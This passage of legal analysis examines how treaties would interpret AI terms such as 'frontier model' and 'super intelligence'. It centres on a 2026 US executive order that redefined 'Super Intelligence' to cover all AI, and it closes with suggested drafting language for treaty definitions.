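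The term "frontier model" raises a different problem, because even a court that accepts evolutive interpretation has to decide how the term's coverage changes as the frontier moves. If the court uses the frontier on the day of the dispute, the treaty no longer covers older models, even though its purpose could support covering them. Drafters who wanted the term to cover every model that had ever been at the frontier would have to say so in the text.

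Until September 2026, "superintelligence" had a reasonably stable meaning of AI far beyond human ability. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would use the term for AI in general. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls this an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Lee (2026), in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*, reports that a State Department official told the bureau responsible for UN missions the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in its "documents and positions".

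The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on 29 September. Its definition of Super Intelligence, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), covers the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing US statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so the US executive branch's term "Super Intelligence" now includes spam filters.

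The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, says the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged, but warns that federal terms may diverge from international standards. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition, so the borrowed meaning may be temporary.

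Usage varies within the United States. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Giella found both terms on federal websites. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in the same week as Trump's speech. They meant one type of AI, but in the executive branch's new vocabulary the same words would describe a ban on nearly all AI.

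Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 prohibits "the development of super intelligence" without defining the term. If the American usage applied, the treaty would prohibit spam filters. That result is absurd enough for an interpreter to consult the drafting records under Article 32, and they would presumably show that nobody intended it. Clauses are riskier when both meanings are plausible. If the parties promise to "notify each other of serious incidents involving super intelligence", one government might report every serious AI accident while the other reports nothing, on the ground that no system has yet surpassed the best human minds.

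Other countries' reactions could become evidence in such a dispute. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes China's Foreign Ministry as saying that it "respects the U.S. formulation". B.T.'s *USA vil have internationale partnere til at bruge ordet superintelligens* (2026) reports that in October the US Treasury wanted international partners to adopt the term too. An American lawyer might cite the Chinese statement as background to a later treaty, but China could respect the term without agreeing to its meaning. The statement also could not count as later practice under a treaty that did not yet exist.

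Translation can also make a term's scope unclear. A treaty between the two countries would probably have equally authoritative English and Chinese texts. If the English text said "super intelligence" and the Chinese text used the ordinary term for AI, Article 33 of the Vienna Convention would presume that both terms had the same meaning. If the Convention's other rules of interpretation did not remove the difference, an interpreter would choose the meaning that best reconciled the texts with the treaty's purpose. That could be the narrower English sense for a ban on one extreme kind of system, or the broader Chinese sense for a duty to report incidents.

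A treaty's own definition prevents most of these arguments, because it shows that the parties intended a special meaning. It should describe the systems in full instead of referring to a national statute that may change. Drafters could add a sentence to protect the definition from political renaming:

> These definitions apply whatever name a Party's law or government uses for such systems.
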